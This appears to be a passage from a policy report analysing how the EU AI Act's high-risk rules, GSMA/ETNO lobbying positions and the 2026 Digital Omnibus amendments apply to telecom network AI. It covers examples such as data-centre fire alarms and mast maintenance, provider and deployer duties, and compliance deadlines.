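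The antenna system is very probably not high-risk, even though a wrong forecast could switch off the only antenna within reach of somebody having a heart attack. That danger is real, but it comes from a loss of service, and the system was never a safeguard against it. In its road traffic examples, the Commission excludes a tool that analyses traffic flow partly because the tool does not itself trigger changes that could affect safety. The antenna system does act on its own forecasts, but the examples for digital infrastructure contain no such condition.

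The second system detects fire in a data centre and sets off the alarm. The law is much clearer here because the Commission, citing recital 55, gives a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as its only example of a high-risk system in digital infrastructure. The system protects the building and the people in it, and the data centre can process data without it. If a critical entity runs the data centre, the system is high-risk. The Commission adds that none of the Article 6(3) exemptions apply, and having a guard confirm each alarm would not change the classification.

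An AI system might not be high-risk if there is an independent backup. The European Commission says the assessment should take account of any independent system that directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. An operator with conventional smoke detectors and sprinklers could therefore argue that its AI is only an extra. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed, since most data centres presumably have such equipment and the Commission still chose the fire alarm as its example of a high-risk system.

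Fault detection and predictive maintenance fall between these two cases and are harder to classify. The Commission counts a system that detects worn parts as high-risk if neglecting those parts could directly lead to physical damage and injury. Software that monitors a mast for corrosion might qualify, because a mast can fall on someone. Software that predicts router failures probably would not. But the Commission excludes predictive maintenance on roads when it is only one of several precautions, and according to McCann FitzGerald, it treats gas pipelines similarly if the existing safety systems work independently.

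The Commission's treatment of electricity is less reassuring for telecom operators. McCann FitzGerald also reports that the Commission treats AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to monitor functions such as load distribution and stability. This seems technically very similar to the alarm analysis that AT&T and KT do. The difference may be that an unstable grid can damage equipment and injure people, while an unstable phone network mostly stops working, but the draft has no telecom example of anomaly detection to confirm this.

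The AI system in ETNO's hospital example is probably not high-risk. The sector test no longer applies, and the Commission excludes AI that adapts a network to "tailored customer needs", which fairly describes smart connectivity. The best argument for a broader reading is still that the system arguably directly protects the health of a patient whose monitoring depends on the connection. But it would have to be a safeguard that the connection could function without, and a system that guarantees the quality of a connection may well be part of what makes it work.

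### What the GSMA has asked for since

The GSMA was not satisfied with the adopted text. In its October 2024 policy guide, it wrote that the EU "must ensure use cases specific to mobile network operators are excluded" from the high-risk category. This demand goes further than "as a rule". It would also base the exclusion on who uses the AI, although in 2021 the GSMA and ETNO had welcomed a bill based on uses instead of sectors.

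In practice, the demand might change little. The uses most specific to operators, such as managing radio capacity, already seem to fall outside the entry, and a fire alarm in a data centre is not specific to operators. The main benefit would be certainty in borderline cases such as mast maintenance.

The guide also gives members a misleading account of the exemptions. The GSMA says that a listed system is not high-risk if it is "purely accessory" to human decision-making. That was the Council's wording in 2022, but the adopted Article 6(3) does not use it.

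A year later the associations concentrated on the definition of a safety component. In October 2025, Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a more precise definition in the law, and for a clear separation of safety from cybersecurity and ordinary operations. They proposed that a component should not count if its sole purpose was to prevent any of the following:

- indirect or consequential damage;
- non-physical damage, such as moral harm or infringements of rights;
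- damage caused by third parties, including through intermediation services.

The associations wanted the same approach under the Radio Equipment Directive, the EU's product law for devices that transmit or receive radio signals. They feared that AI used to protect radio equipment from cyberattack would become high-risk through the product-safety route after lawmakers had excluded it from Annex III.

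The second and third exclusions appear almost word for word in the European Commission's draft of May 2026. The first does not, although the Commission's insistence on direct protection has much the same effect. The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, but the Commission may have taken the wording from the associations' paper, or both may have taken it from an earlier text. The Commission consulted stakeholders before writing the draft and took comments on it until 23 June 2026, but searches found no GSMA reply to either consultation.

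The guidelines are apparently still in draft. Their general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The exclusions most useful to operators, for network optimisation and load prediction, are examples in that draft, so a national authority or a court could still disagree with them.

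## What providers and deployers must do, and from when

Once a system counts as high-risk, most of the Act's duties fall on its provider, as the GSMA wanted. In their 2021 paper, ETNO and GSMA welcomed the Commission's distinction between providers and those further down the chain (users, importers and distributors). They reasoned that in many cases only the provider knows whether a system needs an update and can supply it.

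### The case for putting the burden on providers

ETNO had made a broader version of the argument in 2020, when it invoked the "polluter pays principle", the rule in environmental law that whoever causes pollution bears the cost. It wanted liability to focus on hardware manufacturers and software developers, so that the deployer at the end of the chain would not be "left alone".

But ETNO also said that obligations should fall on whoever is best suited to bear them, which is a different test. A vendor may be best placed to prevent a fault that an operator causes by misusing the product. In one of ETNO's own examples, a research institution develops some AI, a company builds it into a service, and a government agency uses the service for something high-risk. The institution may not have foreseen this use, so it is hard to see why it should answer for the agency's choice.

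GSMA and ETNO made a better argument in their 2023 reply to BEREC, based on who has the information. They wrote that operators may be unable to assess a model's risks or test updates properly because they depend on vendors, and warned that this could lead to disputes over liability.

Three years earlier, ETNO had suggested that lawmakers consider making producers of high-risk systems both provide and install updates. The two positions are compatible if the operator can test an update before the vendor installs it, but ETNO did not ask for such testing in 2020.

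The adopted Act only partly meets the complaint about information. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks, planned changes and maintenance. Deployers get no general right to inspect the model or test an update in advance. Article 13 does not apply outside the high-risk category, where the associations wanted network AI to be, so any success they had on classification reduced the information that the Act obliges vendors to give operators. For most network software, an operator that wants more information has to negotiate for it.

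### An operator buys a fault-prediction tool

Suppose an operator buys a tool that predicts faults from sensor data. Most such tools are probably not high-risk, but assume this one is because it warns engineers when a mast is close to collapse.

As long as the operator uses the tool as the vendor sold it, the operator is a deployer. Article 26 requires it to:

- follow the vendor's instructions and put competent, trained people in charge of oversight;
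- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the tool, suspend its use and alert the vendor and the authorities if it may endanger people, and report serious incidents;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

The law firm Taylor Wessing lists two further duties: to inform affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and to inform people when such a system is used in decisions about them. The second duty has little relevance to a tool that makes predictions about steel.

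Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A telecom operator might count as providing a public service, but it wouldn't need an assessment for the mast tool, because Article 27 exempts systems under the infrastructure entry in Annex III (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*). Freshfields, another law firm, confirms that the exemption includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure. The operator would still need an assessment before it used AI to score the creditworthiness of customers who buy phones in instalments.

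The operator can become the provider in three ways, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's consolidated text.

If the operator puts its own name on the vendor's tool, for example to sell it to smaller operators, the operator becomes the provider. A contract can still leave the provider's duties with the vendor.

**It substantially modifies the tool.** CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains the test. A modification is substantial if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. (A conformity assessment is the check that a system meets the requirements. For infrastructure systems, the provider does it without an outside body.)

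CERRE applies the test to recruitment software, but its cases also apply to masts. Retraining the tool on the latest year of sensor readings is probably routine if the vendor planned for it. Adding drone photographs and letting the tool cancel inspections by itself would very likely be substantial. Changing the alarm threshold in the vendor's own settings menu is harder to classify, because the code stays the same but the tool may now miss a failing mast. CERRE points out that the vendor has a strategic choice in how broadly it defines the initial assessment. Later changes are more likely to fall within a broad assessment, while a narrow one leaves more of the reassessment to others.

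An operator can become a provider by changing a tool's purpose. For example, predicting router failures is not a high-risk use, but an operator that adapts software sold for that purpose to watch for collapsing masts becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

As provider, the operator needs a quality management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment, a CE marking and an entry in a national register. The vendor is no longer the provider of that system but must help the operator. The 2026 amendments specify that the vendor must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. They also introduce fines for failing to cooperate.

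An operator that takes over the provider's duties can therefore demand more from its vendor than it could as a deployer. But Article 25 protects the vendor's trade secrets, so the two may disagree about how much the vendor must reveal. The vendor also owes no help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one, so vendors of general network software have good reason to include that condition in their contracts.

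If the vendor releases a substantial update itself, it remains the provider and must do the new assessment. But even a routine update can cause problems in other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one system's recalibrated risk scores feed into several others, which may then perform worse even though they haven't been changed. The same could happen if the operator's mast warnings feed into separate software that schedules repair crews. CERRE considers it an open question how responsibility should be divided in such chains, which supports the operators' request to test updates first.

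### The objections of 2021 and the adopted text

ETNO and GSMA accepted the division of roles but thought many of the individual duties were costly or excessive. The table compares their main objections with the current law.

| Subject | Objection or request in 2021 | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Keeping it for ten years is excessive | Still ten years (Article 18) |
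| Logs | Keeping them is a burden, and the rules need more detail | Kept for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) |
| Data quality | Nobody can show that data are "free of errors and complete" | Required "to the best extent possible" for the intended purpose (Article 10) |
| Retention of training data | Set a time limit based on how often the system is retrained | No such limit; authorities can demand access to the data (Article 74) |
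| Retraining | New assessment only if the change makes the risks worse | New assessment after any substantial modification (Article 43) |
| Distributors | Ask for a certificate, but do not assess compliance | Check the CE marking, documents and some specific provider duties (Article 24) |
| Trade secrets | Authorities should have grounds for concern before they demand proof | Authorities must give reasons and request only what is strictly necessary (Articles 21 and 78) |
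| Fines | Too high | For most high-risk duties, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, down from €20 million or 4% in the bill (Article 99) |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Every member state should have to set one up | Mandatory, by 2 August 2027 (Article 57) |
| AI Board | Include business, researchers and consumers | Members represent governments; others sit on an advisory forum (Articles 65 and 67) |

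The change to the data quality requirement is probably the most useful to providers. A network with thousands of masts always has broken sensors and missing readings, so no provider could have met the original requirement.

The associations argued that providers normally retrain a system to make it more accurate, which reduces risk. That is often true, but CERRE notes that retraining can also shift accuracy between groups. A mast model retrained mostly on city data could improve on average and get worse in the mountains. If the rule required an assessment only when the risks had grown, the provider would have to do much of the assessment just to learn whether the rule applied. The existing rule is also less strict than it sounds, because Article 43 exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in advance, as the Commission's bill already did. The EU's general guide to product rules,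 which CERRE cites, says that a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification did not affect.

The law is less clear on how long providers must keep training data. ETNO objected in 2020 to storing it for an undefined time, because the volumes can be enormous. The ten-year rule covers documents and does not mention data sets, so a provider can probably delete old data, but it would then have little to show an authority that exercised its right of access.

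The maximum fine for breaching the data rules fell further, from €30 million or 6% of turnover, the bill's highest band, to the €15 million or 3% that applies to most other high-risk duties. The maximum for prohibited practices rose to €35 million or 7%.

Industry did not get its seats on the AI Board, but the advisory forum has started work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the forum met on 16 November 2026 and elected two co-chairs, one from a Portuguese AI analytics company and the other from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a non-profit.

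### Where the associations wanted more regulation

ETNO and GSMA asked for several additional rules, including mandatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. Their most specific request concerned security. The bill covered attacks that corrupt training data or trick a model with misleading inputs. They wanted to add "exploratory attacks", in which somebody probes a finished model to learn about its training data, such as whether it included a certain customer's records. Article 15 now mentions "confidentiality attacks", a term that covers this.

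They also wanted providers to document every step of data processing and clearly mark the source of any pre-trained model. They considered the bill's minimum logging requirements too weak to make the decisions of deep neural networks traceable. This seems to conflict with their complaint, in the same paper, about the cost of keeping logs. It makes more sense from a buyer's point of view, since the vendor would do most of the documenting and the operator would learn more about what it had bought.

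### Waiting for standards

The associations' timing requests mostly concerned guidelines and harmonised standards. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write to support a law. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it complies with the corresponding legal requirement. Without one, a provider has to work out for itself how much accuracy or documentation is enough.

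In 2021, ETNO and GSMA asked for guidelines on implementing the requirements three years before the law's entry into force. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so a literal reading would make the guidelines due three months before the paper's own date. The associations may have meant three years before the duties applied. Even counting back from the present date for Annex III systems, December 2027, the guidelines would have been due in December 2024. The Commission published its draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, after missing the Act's deadline of 2 February.

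The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the Act's harmonised standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out that month, and the rest were still under development.

The associations wanted the standards bodies to write the standards and objected to the Commission's plan to write specifications itself. Under the adopted Article 41, the Commission may write specifications if the standards are late. The route the associations preferred was slow, though the Commission's specifications might have been late as well.

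### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The GSMA's blog post of October 2024 gave August 2027 for high-risk rules in general, which was correct only for AI in regulated products. An operator that relied on it would have prepared its recruitment software a year late. The associations' December 2025 paper gives the correct date for Annex III.

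By then the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* of 19 November 2025 had proposed a delay that would link the starting dates to the availability of standards and guidance. The rules for Annex III systems would have applied six months after these became available, and no later than December 2027.

Connect Europe and the GSMA welcomed the delay but asked for a year instead of six months, because companies cannot begin their internal compliance work until the standards are final. They also wanted the date for both Annex I and Annex III to be August 2028, and suggested separating the deadlines from the rest of the proposal so that lawmakers could pass them before August 2026.

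Lawmakers kept the package together and only just finished in time. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to ERTICO, a transport partnership, and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The enacted text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaces the Commission's link to standards with fixed dates. The main dates for operators are now:

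| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including critical infrastructure and recruitment |
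| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |

The associations got sixteen more months for Annex III systems, but they did not get the single date or a guaranteed year to prepare after the standards appear. If a standard appears after 2 December 2026, companies will have less than a year to prepare. The recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) justify the two dates by pointing out that the original Act also staggered them.

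The associations had also praised the Commission's proposal to end registration for listed systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. Lawmakers kept the requirement but shortened the form. Companies must still support staff training in AI literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The Commission justified the delay by saying that standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up the national authorities. Parliament and the Council gave the same reasons in the recitals. They wrote that starting on time could raise costs by more than keeping the original date would justify.

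Critics attack the result from opposite sides. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk AI and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave Brussels more time. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) partly supports this by stressing that the main provisions remain. In November 2026, Uuk reported that civil-society groups were instead urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

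"Cosmetic" is too strong a word for telecom operators, because the Omnibus also states in Article 6 that AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, is not a safety component. Previously, operators had to rely mainly on the Commission's non-binding draft guidelines for this. But under the next paragraph of Article 6, a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. That paragraph does not specify whether the danger must be direct, so the argument about networks that carry emergency calls could start again.

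The delay also gives vendors more time to qualify for an exemption for existing products. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market before the new duties start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. The recitals apply this to the type and model, so one unit sold in time covers later units of the same design. A vendor could sell its mast tool to one operator in November 2027 and go on selling it unchanged for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. For job applicants and others whom the high-risk rules protect, the wait could therefore be much longer than sixteen months. How many vendors will benefit is less certain, since AI products change often and a significant redesign ends the exemption.
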